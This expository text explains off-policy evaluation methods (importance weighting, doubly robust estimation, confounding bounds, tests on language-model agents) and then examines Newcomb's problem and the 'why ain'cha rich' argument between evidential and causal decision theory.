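The judge can weight each pull separately if the target policy is fixed and the slot machine has no memory. This fails if earlier actions affect later rewards, or if the target is a learning agent whose choices depend on what it has already seen. The judge then has to multiply the return of the whole run by the product of the weights for each pull, ρ₁ × ρ₂ × … × ρ_T.

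In the example, the mean squared weight of a single step is

0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 4² = 3.25

If the steps are independent, the mean squared weight of a ten-step run is 3.25¹⁰, or about 131,000. The judge therefore needs roughly 131,000 logged runs to match the precision of one run of the target policy. The target policy would pull arm 2 at least seven times in 88% of its ten-step runs, while the logging policy does so in fewer than one run in a thousand. A log of 1,000 runs will contain one such run, or perhaps none, but the estimate depends mostly on such runs.

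Suppose the logging policy tosses a fair coin between two actions at every step, and the target policy always takes the first. On average, only one ten-step run in 1,024 matches the target throughout, and importance weighting gives all the others a weight of zero. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls this problem the curse of horizon and notes that it limits importance weighting to target policies very close to the logging policy. The log itself may still be adequate, since 1,000 of these ten-step runs contain about 5,000 examples of each action.

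Judges often try to limit the effect of large weights. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, which keeps the estimate within the range of the observed returns. But it introduces some bias, and if one run has nearly all the weight, the estimate is close to that run's return. Capping large weights also reduces the variance, but it discounts the runs that most resemble the target policy's.

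### Fitted models and doubly robust estimation

The judge can use the log to fit a model of the environment and run the target policy in that model instead of reweighting. For the slot machine, the model consists of two payoff rates, 0.6 and 0.5, and the judge can use it to simulate any procedure for any number of pulls, including one that learns. In more complex environments, small errors can add up, because each wrong prediction may lead the simulated agent into situations that the log covers less well. A related method, fitted Q evaluation, estimates the long-run value of each action directly, but its estimates for actions that the logging policy rarely took are still guesses.

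Doubly robust estimation combines a model with importance weights. If m(a) is the model's prediction for action a, then for a single decision the estimate is

V = Σₐ π(a) × m(a) + (1/n) Σᵢ ρᵢ × (rᵢ − m(aᵢ))

The first sum is the model's estimate, and the second uses the logged rewards to correct its errors. Suppose the model has the right rate for arm 1 but puts arm 2 at 0.3 instead of 0.5. Its estimate of the target policy's value is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36. In the log, rewards from the 200 pulls of arm 2 average 0.2 more than predicted, and each pull has a weight of 4, so the correction is 200 × 4 × 0.2 / 1,000 = 0.16. Adding this to 0.36 again gives 0.52.

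The estimate also survives the opposite mistake. If the judge wrongly believes that the logging policy chose both arms equally often, the weights become 0.4 and 1.6. With the right model this does no harm, because the prediction errors add up to zero on each arm:

| | Right model | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Right weights | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Wrong weights | 0.52 | 0.42 |

The method is called doubly robust because it needs only a good model or good weights, not both. Dudík, Langford and Li applied this technique from statistics to policy evaluation in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011). In a longer study, *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015), Dudík, Erhan and colleagues found that it reduced the variance of the estimates across their experiments. As with AIVAT's corrections in poker, the model's predictions can be poor without biasing the result, as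 long as the probabilities are right. But these experiments concerned single decisions. Over a long run of decisions the weights still multiply, and even small prediction errors become large when multiplied by weights in the thousands.

### Weighting situations instead of histories

Long histories are less of a problem if different histories lead to the same situation. Suppose arm 1 always takes the agent to room 1 and arm 2 to room 2, and the reward depends only on the room. The logging agent spends 80% of its time in room 1, and the target agent would spend 20% of its time there. The judge can weight each visit by the ratio of these shares, as Kallus and Zhou (2020) do in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*:

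w(s) = (target policy's share of time in s) / (logging policy's share of time in s)

The weights are 0.25 and 4 for runs of any length, so the mean squared weight stays at 3.25 instead of rising to 131,000.

In practice, the judge has to estimate from logged transitions how much time the target policy would spend in each situation. This works only if the description of a situation includes everything from the past that affects the future. For example, the room number isn't enough if the machine in room 2 gives a smaller reward after every visit. A language-model agent's situation includes its entire conversation so far, and the same conversation rarely occurs twice, so weighting situations is hardly different from weighting histories.

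### Overlap

All of these methods need overlap, which means the logging policy must have some chance of taking every action the target policy might take in the same situation. If the logging agent had never pulled arm 2, we could infer from the log only that the target policy earns between 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.12 and 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.92. A fitted model would still produce a single number, but it would come from the model's assumptions about arm 2.

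An agent that always takes the action it considers best creates no overlap with any policy that would act differently, so its records can be useless for judging alternatives even if they contain many rewards. Some overlap can also be too little to help. In the medical simulations in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020), limited overlap became a problem after about ten steps.

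### Records of a learning agent

If the logging agent was learning, its early rewards influenced which arms it pulled later, so even the average payoff of each arm is a biased estimate of its true rate. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that these estimates are too low on average for a broad class of procedures, including many standard bandit algorithms. The main condition is that better results from an arm never make the agent less likely to pull it again.

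In their simplest example, an agent pulls each of two arms once, then pulls the arm that did better again, choosing arm 1 if they are tied. With payoff rates of 0.6 and 0.5, arm 1 fails and arm 2 pays in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of runs. In those runs, arm 1's average stays at 0, whereas a second pull would have raised it to 0.3 in expectation. Across all runs, arm 1's average is therefore 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 too low in expectation, and a similar calculation gives a bias of −0.05 for arm 2. Both biases are negative because the agent is more likely to pull an arm again, and so correct its average, after a lucky start than after an unlucky one.

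This is consistent with the finding that the best-scoring of many candidates usually looks better than it is. In the same example, the higher of the two averages has an expected value of 0.75, although neither arm gives a reward more than 60% of the time.

Importance weighting can remove the bias if the judge knows the probability eₜ with which the agent pulled the arm at each step, but the result can be hard to interpret. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, describe a trial of two equally good arms. In the first half, the agent chooses between them at random. In the second, it picks the one that did better 90% of the time. The variance of the weighted average for an arm is proportional to the mean of 1/eₜ, which is

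(1/0.5 + 1/0.9) / 2 = 1.56 if the arm did better in the first half

(1/0.5 + 1/0.1) / 2 = 6 if it did worse

The estimate's precision therefore depends on early luck, and the usual confidence intervals, which assume a normal distribution, aren't reliable.

Hadad and colleagues fix this with a second set of weights, hₜ. They compute a doubly robust score for each step and average the scores using these weights, which they choose so that the sum of hₜ²/eₜ is nearly the same in every run. In the two-stage trial, hₜ = √eₜ would achieve this because every term then equals 1. The estimate's error divided by its estimated standard error is approximately normal in long runs, so ordinary confidence intervals work again. *Post-Contextual-Bandit Inference* (2021) extends this kind of result to agents that receive information about each case before choosing.

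Neither method can help if the agent stops trying an arm altogether. With the explore-first procedure, the judge can instead use only the trial pulls. The number of trial pulls was fixed in advance, so their average reward is an unbiased estimate, although 20 pulls per arm are too few to make it precise.

### When the log leaves something out

Importance weighting also assumes that the log includes every confounder, meaning every factor that influenced both the agent's choices and the rewards. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) gives the example of physicians who prescribe an expensive drug mainly to wealthier patients. If those patients are better nourished and would have recovered anyway, the records make the drug look more effective than it is.

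Their main example is a casino with two slot machines that exploit the gamblers' habits. Sober gamblers choose machine 1 when the machines aren't blinking and machine 2 when they are. Drunk gamblers do the opposite. The machines detect whether a gambler is drunk and adjust their payoff rates accordingly. An asterisk marks the gambler's natural choice:

| | Sober, not blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, not blinking | Drunk, blinking |
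|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 10%* | 50% | 40% | 20%* |
| Machine 2 | 50% | 10%* | 20%* | 40% |

The four situations are equally common. Gamblers who play freely win (10 + 10 + 20 + 20)/4 = 15% of the time. If an inspector assigns them to machines at random, they win 30% of the time, which is the legal minimum. In both cases, the two machines appear equally good.

Yet a gambler can win 45% of the time without knowing how the machines work, by noticing which machine they are inclined to play and choosing the other one. Someone drawn to machine 1 is either sober with no blinking lights or drunk with blinking lights, and machine 2 pays more in both cases. The inclination carries information about the hidden circumstances, and in this casino it is as useful as knowing them fully, because the other machine is always the better one.

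Importance weighting applied to records of free play would give every policy an estimated win rate of 15%, including random choice, which actually wins 30% of the time. More records would only make the judge more certain of the wrong number. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that random assignment breaks the link between natural inclination and action, which is why it removes this error. But random assignment also discards the information in the inclination, so it can't show that a gambler could win more than 30% of the time.

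Bareinboim and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs of 1,000 plays each. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which ignored the inclination, had an average regret of 150 compared with the best choice in each situation, about the same as choosing at random. Regret fell to 11 when the algorithm took the inclination into account, and to 0.9 when it also used the free-play records. Those records were a misleading guide to the machines, but they correctly showed how often people win when they follow their inclination, so the algorithm only had to learn what happens when they don't.

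With a second set of payoff rates, machine 1 looks better in the records of free play, where it wins 40% of the time and machine 2 wins only 15%. In the experiment, which assigns machines at random, machine 2 is slightly better, at 37.5% compared with 35%. Going against one's inclination again wins 45% of the time, more than either machine does on its own.

The casino is an extreme case, but *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which retells the story, describes the situation as far from contrived. For example, a company that wants to replace its support staff with an AI agent may have records of which refunds the staff approved, but not of how the customers sounded on the phone. If the staff used the customers' tone to recognize fraud, the records will make approving refunds look safer than it would be for an agent that reads only the text.

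### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

A judge who can't rule out a confounder can still ask how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. Kallus and Zhou use a model in which a confounder can make the true odds of the logged action on any pull differ from the odds estimated from the log by at most a factor of Γ. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding.

In the log from the beginning of this section, the odds of pulling arm 2 are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. If Γ is 2, the true odds on any given pull lie between 0.125 and 0.5, and the true probability lies between 1/9 and 1/3. Each pull of arm 2 therefore stands for between 3 and 9 pulls, instead of exactly 5, although the 200 pulls must still stand for 1,000 in total. Arm 2 looks worst if its 100 wins stand for 3 pulls each and its 100 losses for 7 each, which gives a payoff rate of 0.3. Reversing these numbers gives 0.7. The same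 calculation for arm 1 gives a range from 0.54 to 0.64, so the target policy earns between

0.2 × 0.54 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.35 and 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.69

Without confounding, the target policy's 0.52 is below the logging policy's 0.58. With Γ = 2, the judge can no longer tell which policy is better. The upper limit for the target policy reaches 0.58 when Γ is about 1.22, a threshold called the design sensitivity. Ignoring sampling error, the judge can conclude that the target policy is worse only if the hidden factor never changes the odds of a choice by more than about 22%.

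The judge can't estimate Γ from the log, because the log doesn't contain the hidden factor. To choose a plausible value, the judge must know how the logging agent made its decisions. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge can trust the estimate despite the confounding if the range is narrow, but should collect better data first if it is wide. This holds only if the chosen Γ is large enough. In the casino, the hidden circumstances completely determine the gambler's choice, so no finite Γ is large enough.

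Hidden factors do much more damage if they affect every decision in a run. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which a coin toss determines whether the agent wins, whatever it does, and also slightly influences the logging agent's actions. With Γ = 2 in their version of the model, which compares the odds under any two values of the hidden factor, the agent takes action 1 at each step with a probability of 59% if the coin shows a win and 41% if it shows a loss. After ten steps, runs in which the agent took action 1 every time are 32 times as likely to be wins as losses. Always taking action 1 and never taking it both win half the time, but even with unlimited data, off-policy evaluation would estimate that the first policy wins 97% of the time and the second 3%.

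Namkoong and colleagues therefore concentrate on cases where only one decision is confounded. For example, a doctor's first decision may depend on unrecorded impressions, while later treatment follows a protocol. They used Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator to compare two policies that differed only in whether patients received antibiotics at the start. They generated records with a true Γ of 5. Their bounds still showed that antibiotics were better for any Γ up to 5.6. A cruder bound, which scales every return by Γ in the least favourable direction, supported this conclusion only up to 1.75.

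In a simulation of speech therapy for autistic children, standard off-policy evaluation rated the worse of two policies higher at Γ = 2, and the bounds correctly showed that confounding could explain its apparent advantage. But Namkoong and colleagues built the kind of confounding their method assumes into both simulations, so the results don't show how often real records meet that assumption.

Kallus and Zhou handle runs of unlimited length by assuming that the agent's earlier actions don't affect the hidden factor, which could be a patient's income or a fresh random event at every step. Their bounds are sharp, meaning that every value in the range is compatible with the data and the assumptions. They note that the bounds might have to be exponentially wider if earlier actions could affect the hidden factor.

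The Women's Health Initiative ran an observational study and a clinical trial at the same time, so researchers could learn a treatment policy from the observational records and test it on the trial data. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) reports that policies learned this way could do harm if the method didn't account for confounding, and could improve on the baseline if it did.

### Tests with language models

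Importance weighting can be unreliable for language models, even though they assign a probability to every response, because a response's weight is the product of the probability ratios of all its tokens. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested the method on 4,961 prompts and five policies, using GPT-5's ratings as the standard. Weighted importance sampling ranked pairs of policies correctly only 38% of the time, worse than guessing. A method that stabilized the weights raised the effective sample size from less than 1% of the log to more than 80%, but its rankings were still right only 47% of the time.

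The effective sample size can be high even when the log lacks responses typical of the target policy. For example, setting every weight to 1 would give a perfect effective sample size, but the estimate would just be the logging policy's own average. Landesberg and Narayan therefore also measured the share of logged responses that were typical of the target policy. For policies that differed meaningfully from the logging policy, this share was between 19% and 49%. They recommend not relying on logged data when the share is below 70%.

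Having each policy write new responses and scoring them with a calibrated language model gave the right ranking 94% of the time. Landesberg and Narayan recommend this method in their software. It isn't off-policy evaluation, because it requires running the target policy. Running the policy is easy for single responses, but an agent that takes many steps may spend money or cause damage while it runs.

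Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, tested several methods on such agents, using four benchmarks that include online shopping and household tasks. The weights of whole runs spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. Liu and colleagues compared each method's ranking of the policies with their true ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship:

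| Method | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Importance sampling | −0.61 |
| Doubly robust estimation | −0.15 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 0.10 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.48 |
| Learned world model | 0.82 |

The result for weighted importance sampling is partly spurious. A single run often had almost all the weight, and some of the positive correlations came from weights too small for the computer to represent. The world model is Liu and colleagues' own method. It learns from the logged runs how the environment responds. It then simulates observations, and the target agent chooses an action after each one.

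The world model's results are promising, but each comparison involved only five or ten policies, and in one case the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.91 to 1. Most of the policies were the same agent with different proportions of random actions. A judge who assumed that more randomness leads to lower rewards might have ranked many of them correctly without any log. The tests measured only rankings, so they don't show whether the model can predict how much reward an agent would get.

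### Warning signs

A judge can check for several signs that an off-policy estimate is unreliable:

- The effective sample size is small, or the estimate changes a lot when the judge leaves out the run with the largest weight.
- The average weight is far from 1, which is its expected value. In the ten-step example, a log of 1,000 runs would usually have an average weight well below 1, because the runs that matter most are missing.
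- The weights look good only after capping or normalizing. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) examines a common check, which asks whether the reweighted groups have similar recorded characteristics. Over long runs the weights vary too much for the check to be conclusive, and capping or normalizing them biases it towards a pass.
- The recorded probabilities are wrong. If the target policy is a copy of the logging policy, every weight should be 1 and the effective sample size should be 100% of the log. Landesberg and Narayan got 26% for such a copy.
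- The logged choices depended on something that isn't in the log, such as a memory file, an operator's private instructions or a person who decided which cases the agent received.

Only the last of these can fail to show up in the numbers, so the judge has to find out how the logging agent worked and what information it had. If any of the signs are present, a few new runs of the target agent may help more than a better analysis of the old ones. As a compromise, Liu and colleagues suggest using the log to rank the candidates, then running only those that rank highest or are hardest to tell apart.

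## The argument from riches in Newcomb's problem

In the examples so far, a judge could imagine putting two agents in the same circumstances, for instance by having Agents A and B swap slot machines. "The same circumstances" is harder to define when someone predicts how each agent will choose and sets the payoffs accordingly. The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known problem of this kind, and Nozick's *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) introduced it to philosophers.

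An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). The day before, a reliable predictor predicted this choice. If it predicted one-boxing, it put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. Otherwise it left that box empty. The agent knows all this except what the prediction was.

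| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Whatever the opaque box contains, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. But most people who take one box leave with $1 million, while most who take both leave with $1,000. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) recounts that Nozick put the problem to many friends and students. Almost all of them found the right choice obvious, but they split about evenly over which it was.

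### Evidential and causal decision theory

Both sides agree that an agent should weigh the value of each possible result by its probability. They disagree about what it means to assign a probability on the supposition that the agent chooses a certain act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* identifies two basic types of answer to this question.

Let K stand for a possible state of the world that the agent can't influence, such as the million being in the box, and let v(A, K) be the payoff of act A in that state. Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the highest value of

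V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × v(A, K)

where P(K | A) is the probability of K given that the agent chooses A. Suppose the predictor is 90% reliable, so that whichever act the agent chooses, there is a 90% probability that the predictor predicted it. Then

one box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

both boxes: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

so the theory recommends taking one box. The predictor could be much worse without changing this, because one-boxing has the higher value whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% reliable.

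Causal decision theory leaves out the condition:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × v(A, K)

If p is the probability that the million is in the box, one-boxing is worth p × 1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Causal decision theory therefore recommends two-boxing for any p. Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave an early version of the theory in 1978. Dorst explains in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* that their formula uses the probabilities of sentences of the form "If I were to do A, S would happen". It also recommends two-boxing, because "If I were to take one box, I would get a million" is true only if the million is already there.

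Causal theorists leave out the condition because an act can be evidence of something without causing it. People who see a therapist are more anxious on average than people who don't, but staying away doesn't in itself make anyone less anxious. In Newcomb's problem, whatever the predictor noticed about the agent is a confounder. If an experimenter assigned the choice at random after the prediction, the two-boxers would end up $1,000 richer on average. Evidentialists can accept this result without changing their view, because their advice is for agents who choose for themselves.

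### The argument from riches

The argument from riches, also known as "Why ain'cha rich?", is the best-known argument for evidential decision theory. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, give a version with roughly these steps:

1. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers are richer on average than two-boxers.
2. Everyone can see this in advance, including the agent who is about to choose.
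3. One-boxing therefore foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. Causal decision theory therefore recommends the foreseeably worse choice.
5. If everyone knows that a choice does better on average, it is rational to make it, so causal decision theory gives bad advice.

The second step is what separates this argument from outcome bias, since nobody can foresee who will win a lottery.

Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, presents the debate as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe points out that she could have won $1,001,000. Luck matters in a single round, where Chloe has a 19% chance of ending up richer than Erica if the predictor's errors are independent. Erica therefore asks what would happen if each of them repeated her choice many times. After 100 rounds, the expected gap between their average winnings is still $799,000, while its standard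 deviation is only about $42,000. With enough rounds, they can be nearly certain what each choice will earn on average, and Erica thinks that whatever is rational to choose repeatedly is also rational to choose once.

This works only if every round is the same choice. If one-boxing today made the predictor expect one-boxing tomorrow, it would cause future millions, and Chloe would reconsider. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, rules this out by assuming that the agents forget earlier rounds and always believe that they are choosing only once. (Agents that learn from repeated play raise different questions, which a later section covers.)

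Repetition therefore rules out luck as an explanation for Erica's greater wealth, but Chloe can still say that their circumstances differed, because Erica had more money in front of her in most rounds.

### Unequal opportunities

Gibbard and Harper gave this reply in 1978, and David Lewis and James Joyce later endorsed it. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis explained that two-boxers like himself never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He called the one-boxers "pre-rewarded", since the money was in the box before they chose and their choice didn't cause it.

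Wells illustrates the reply with a variant in which an observer looks at the agent's eyes instead of predicting the choice. If the observer judges them to be blue, the opaque box contains $1 million, and otherwise it is empty. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and gets $1 million almost every time. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue gets much richer but passes up $1,000 every month, while Green couldn't have done better. Wells suggests that the predictor in Newcomb's problem might be scanning agents' brains for a property that most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. That property would explain the one-boxers' wealth just as eye colour explains Blue's.

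The example shows that an agent can be richer on average without having chosen better. It doesn't show that evidential decision theory is wrong, because an evidentialist would also take both boxes here. Agents know their own eye colour, so their choice gives them no further evidence about what is in the box. In Newcomb's problem they don't know what the scan found, and their choice does give them evidence about the box. An evidentialist can therefore accept what Wells says about Blue and Green but deny that it applies to Newcomb's problem.

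Wells also describes a case in which wealth does reflect good decisions. A coin toss determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. Every month, Watson takes the box for free and Dudley pays $3,000 for it. Watson gains $1,000 a month on average and Dudley loses $2,000. Both get the cheque equally often, so the gap is due to Dudley's payments. According to Wells, an argument from riches needs this kind of equal opportunity, and Newcomb's problem doesn't provide it.

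*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* objects to the causal theorists' notion of opportunity. In a Frankfurt case, a person does something of their own accord, but someone else would have made them do it if they had been about to choose otherwise. Philosophers who use such cases usually claim that the person had no opportunity to do anything else. The paper argues that anyone who accepts this claim can't also use the unequal-opportunity reply. The objection therefore doesn't apply to causal theorists who describe Frankfurt cases differently.

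### Agents who can see the money

Causal theorists have another argument, which Gallow credits to Gibbard and Harper. Suppose both boxes are transparent. Erica and Chloe see that the left box is empty, so each takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. Fred sees a million in his left box and takes only that box, leaving $1,000 behind. Erica and Chloe agree that this was a mistake, since Fred could see the money. But Fred is far richer than Erica. Chloe asks why Erica doesn't conclude that Fred chose better than she did, if riches are evidence of rationality.

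Erica answers that she and Fred didn't make the same choice. In her view, two agents make the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Fred knew that his box contained a million, and Erica knew that hers was empty. But in the original problem, she and Chloe had the same evidence, so she thinks their winnings are comparable.

This answer is consistent and fits the earlier standard of the best policy given what the agent knew. But Schwarz objects in *Why ain'cha rich?* that it assumes what the argument was meant to prove. Arif Ahmed, whose book Schwarz discusses, counts an outcome as foreseeable only if the agent's own evidence makes it foreseeable at the time of the choice. Schwarz replies that ranking choices by expected payoff in this sense is just what evidential decision theory does.

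Schwarz would compare only agents who face the same relevant facts outside their control, including the contents of the opaque box. Two-boxers then always come out $1,000 ahead. He admits that he can't justify this standard without assuming his own view either. Functional decision theory, which the next section discusses, instead treats Fred and Erica as being in the same situation and recommends leaving the $1,000 behind.

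### Equalizing the opportunities

If it isn't fair to compare Erica's winnings with Chloe's, Chloe has to say which comparison would be fair. She could deny that riches have anything to do with rationality, but she finds that too drastic. Gallow has her try four ways of connecting riches to rationality, all for choices between two options.

Let R(B | A) be the average return from choosing B in the long run that an agent who chooses A should expect:

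R(B | A) = Σ P(K | A) × v(B, K)

Erica considers A irrational if R(B | B) is greater than R(A | A), which means that people who choose the alternative earn more than people who choose A. Chloe considers A irrational if R(B | A) is greater than R(A | A), which means that the alternative would have earned more in A's own long run. In Newcomb's problem, the averages are:

| | One-boxer's long run (million there 90% of the time) | Two-boxer's long run (million there 10% of the time) |
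|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

Erica compares $900,000 with $101,000, while Chloe compares the two numbers within a column. The same pattern appeared in the table for agents A and B, where A had the higher total but B did better on each machine. That case was easy to judge because the agents' choices were unrelated to which machine they got. In Newcomb's problem, however, you can tell from an agent's choice which column it is probably in.

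Chloe's test works for Newcomb's boxes but fails in a game with two doors. If the predictor expects the agent to open the black door, it puts $100 behind the white one, and if it expects white, it puts the money behind the black one. It is right 80% of the time. Agents who open the black door therefore average $20, but would have averaged $80 over the same games by opening the white one. Agents who open the white door would likewise have done better with the black one, so both choices fail Chloe's test. Some causal theorists accept that such a game has no rational choice, but Chloe thinks there must be one.

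She therefore tries judging strategies that pick each door with a certain probability. If she picks black half the time, the money is behind each door half the time. Every strategy would then seem to average $50 in that long run, so no alternative would beat hers. Erica points out that this is a mistake, because the predictor predicts which door Chloe will actually open, not just the probabilities. (The game's producers banned coin flips, so her choice is settled in her brain, which the predictor has scanned.) Chloe finds the money only 20% of the time and averages $20. An agent who always opened the black door in her long run would average $50, but only because the predictor would be wrong about that agent half the time. Every strategy fails this test, because it compares a predictable agent with an unpredictable one.

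Chloe could compare the agents on equal terms by treating both as unpredictable. Her strategy would then also average $50 and pass the test. Gallow notes that, for two options, this matches a version of causal decision theory in which agents revise their probabilities while deliberating until neither option looks better.

A game with two envelopes shows what is wrong with this. Envelope Y always contains $20. Envelope X contains $100 if the predictor expects the agent to take Y, and nothing if it expects the agent to take X. The predictor is right 90% of the time. If Chloe takes X with probability x, the probability that X contains the $100 is

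0.1x + 0.9(1 − x)

The two envelopes look equally good to her when this is 20%, which happens when x is 7/8. If the predictor couldn't tell which envelope she would pick, every strategy would average $20 in that long run. But the predictor usually can, so she actually averages

7/8 × $10 + 1/8 × $20 = $11.25

Erica takes Y every time and gets $20. Chloe can't reply that she did as well as anyone could have in her own long run, because always taking Y would have earned $20 there too. Her reply would be true only if the predictor were useless, and she knows it isn't.

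### Wealth created and wealth held

Chloe then gives up looking for a single long run in which to compare everyone. She judges each agent in that agent's own long run, but by how much money the choice added instead of how much the agent ended up with. For two options A and B, the amount that choosing A forgoes is

L(A) = R(B | A) − R(A | A)

and A is irrational if L(A) is greater than L(B). This is a form of regret that holds the contents of the boxes fixed. One-boxing forgoes $901,000 − $900,000 = $1,000, while two-boxing forgoes $100,000 − $101,000 = −$1,000, which means that it adds $1,000. Chloe's test therefore favours taking both boxes. In the game with the doors, each choice forgoes $80 − $20 = $60. Since nobody can avoid this loss, the test allows either door.

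Chloe compares one-boxers to heirs. A large fortune doesn't show that someone invests well if they inherited most of it, and the one-boxer in effect inherits the million from the predictor.

Erica asks why they can't just measure how much each agent's fortune grew. Chloe answers with a version of the game where the predictor pays the contents of the opaque box into the agent's bank account the day before. The agent, who can't check the account, then chooses only whether to take the $1,000. In this version, the agent's fortune grows on the day of the choice only if they take the $1,000. So if Erica and Chloe measured gains from just before the choice, the ranking would depend on when the predictor pays. Comparing what an agent has with what they would have had after the other choice gives the same answer in both versions.

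The envelope game gives Chloe's final proposal its hardest test:

| Choice | Average earned | What the other envelope would have averaged | Average forgone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take X | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| Take Y | $20 | $90 | $70 |

Agents who take Y earn twice as much, but the proposal requires taking X because X forgoes less. Chloe accepts this. She thinks the world can make irrational people rich and leave rational people poor, so only the wealth a choice creates is a sign of rationality.

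Erica calls the result silly, and she has a strong case. In Newcomb's problem, Chloe could at least say that taking both boxes pays more whatever the predictor did, but she can't say that about taking X, which is the worse envelope whenever it is empty. When she takes X, she should expect to find it empty nine times out of ten and to wish she had taken Y. Her defence is that people who take Y forgo even more, an average of $90. But that average is available only to someone who takes X when the predictor expects Y, and people who actually take X find the $100 only one time in ten.

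A better predictor makes the objection stronger. If the predictor is right with probability r, taking X forgoes 100r − 80 dollars and taking Y forgoes 100r − 20. Taking X always forgoes $60 less, so the proposal requires it however reliable the predictor is. With a perfect predictor, agents who follow the proposal get nothing every time and know this in advance, while anyone who takes Y gets $20. Chloe's theory is still consistent, but it keeps very little of the connection she wanted between rationality and riches.

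This is a problem for Gallow's theory, but not necessarily for two-boxing. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, points out that "causal decision theory" now names a family of theories. They all recommend an option that is better whatever the predictor did, as two-boxing is, but they can disagree when there is no such option. So someone could reject Chloe's verdict on the envelopes and still take both boxes.

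Erica also objects that, in the original problem, her long run is full of millions because she leaves the thousands behind, so she should get credit for them. Chloe answers that the predictor could have made all its predictions before the first round, since no choice affects a later prediction. The amount of money in Erica's long run would then have been settled before she chose anything. Erica agrees that leaving the thousands didn't cause the millions. But leaving the thousands is evidence that the millions are there, and she thinks that is enough to give her the credit.

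The two-boxer's poverty is also entirely predictable. *Newcomb University* quotes Ahmed as saying that one-boxing enriches people as surely as water wets them, and Lewis doesn't claim to be surprised by the result. Schwarz says everyone agrees that if agents could choose before the prediction whether to be one-boxers or two-boxers, they should become one-boxers, because that choice would affect the prediction. With a 90% reliable predictor, becoming a one-boxer would be worth $799,000 on average. Causal theorists therefore admit that agents who follow their advice in Newcomb's problem would have been better off with a different decision procedure, but they deny that this makes one-boxing rational once the money is in place.

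### What the two sides disagree about

Lewis asks whether one-boxers could at least agree that a good enough predictor can make irrational people rich. To find out, he imagines a predictor that leaves a million only for agents it expects to do what evidential decision theory calls irrational. There are three possibilities:

- If the theory calls one-boxing irrational, then one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there, so the theory recommends it.
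- If the theory calls two-boxing irrational, the same reasoning makes two-boxing rational.
- If the theory is indifferent, the predictor never leaves a million. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000, so the theory isn't indifferent.

Each possibility contradicts itself, so no such predictor can exist. Announcing a large reward for an act makes the act rational according to evidential decision theory. In a single choice like this one, evidentialists can't foresee that the rational act will make them poorer, and they have no reason to accept the causal theorists' excuse. Lewis concludes with regret that the debate is a standoff. (The next section discusses cases, some with several stages, in which evidentialists are said to end up poorer.)

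The philosopher Adam Bales reached a similar conclusion in 2018. He proposed a condition that both sides could accept, which is that a comparison of agents' winnings is fair only if their circumstances are the same except for their decisions and whatever those decisions make a difference to. Comparing Blue with Green is unfair by this condition because agents know their own eye colour, so their decisions neither change it nor give them evidence about it.

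Whether it is fair to compare one-boxers with two-boxers in Newcomb's problem depends on what "make a difference" means. If a decision makes a difference only to what it causes, the comparison is unfair, because the two groups find different amounts in the opaque box and their decisions didn't cause that. The comparison is fair, and the one-boxers win, if a decision also makes a difference to whatever it is evidence for. Anyone who uses the argument from riches therefore has to reject the causal reading first, which already amounts to rejecting causal decision theory. Bales thinks causal theorists make the corresponding mistake if they argue that decisions should make a difference and assume that this means a causal difference.

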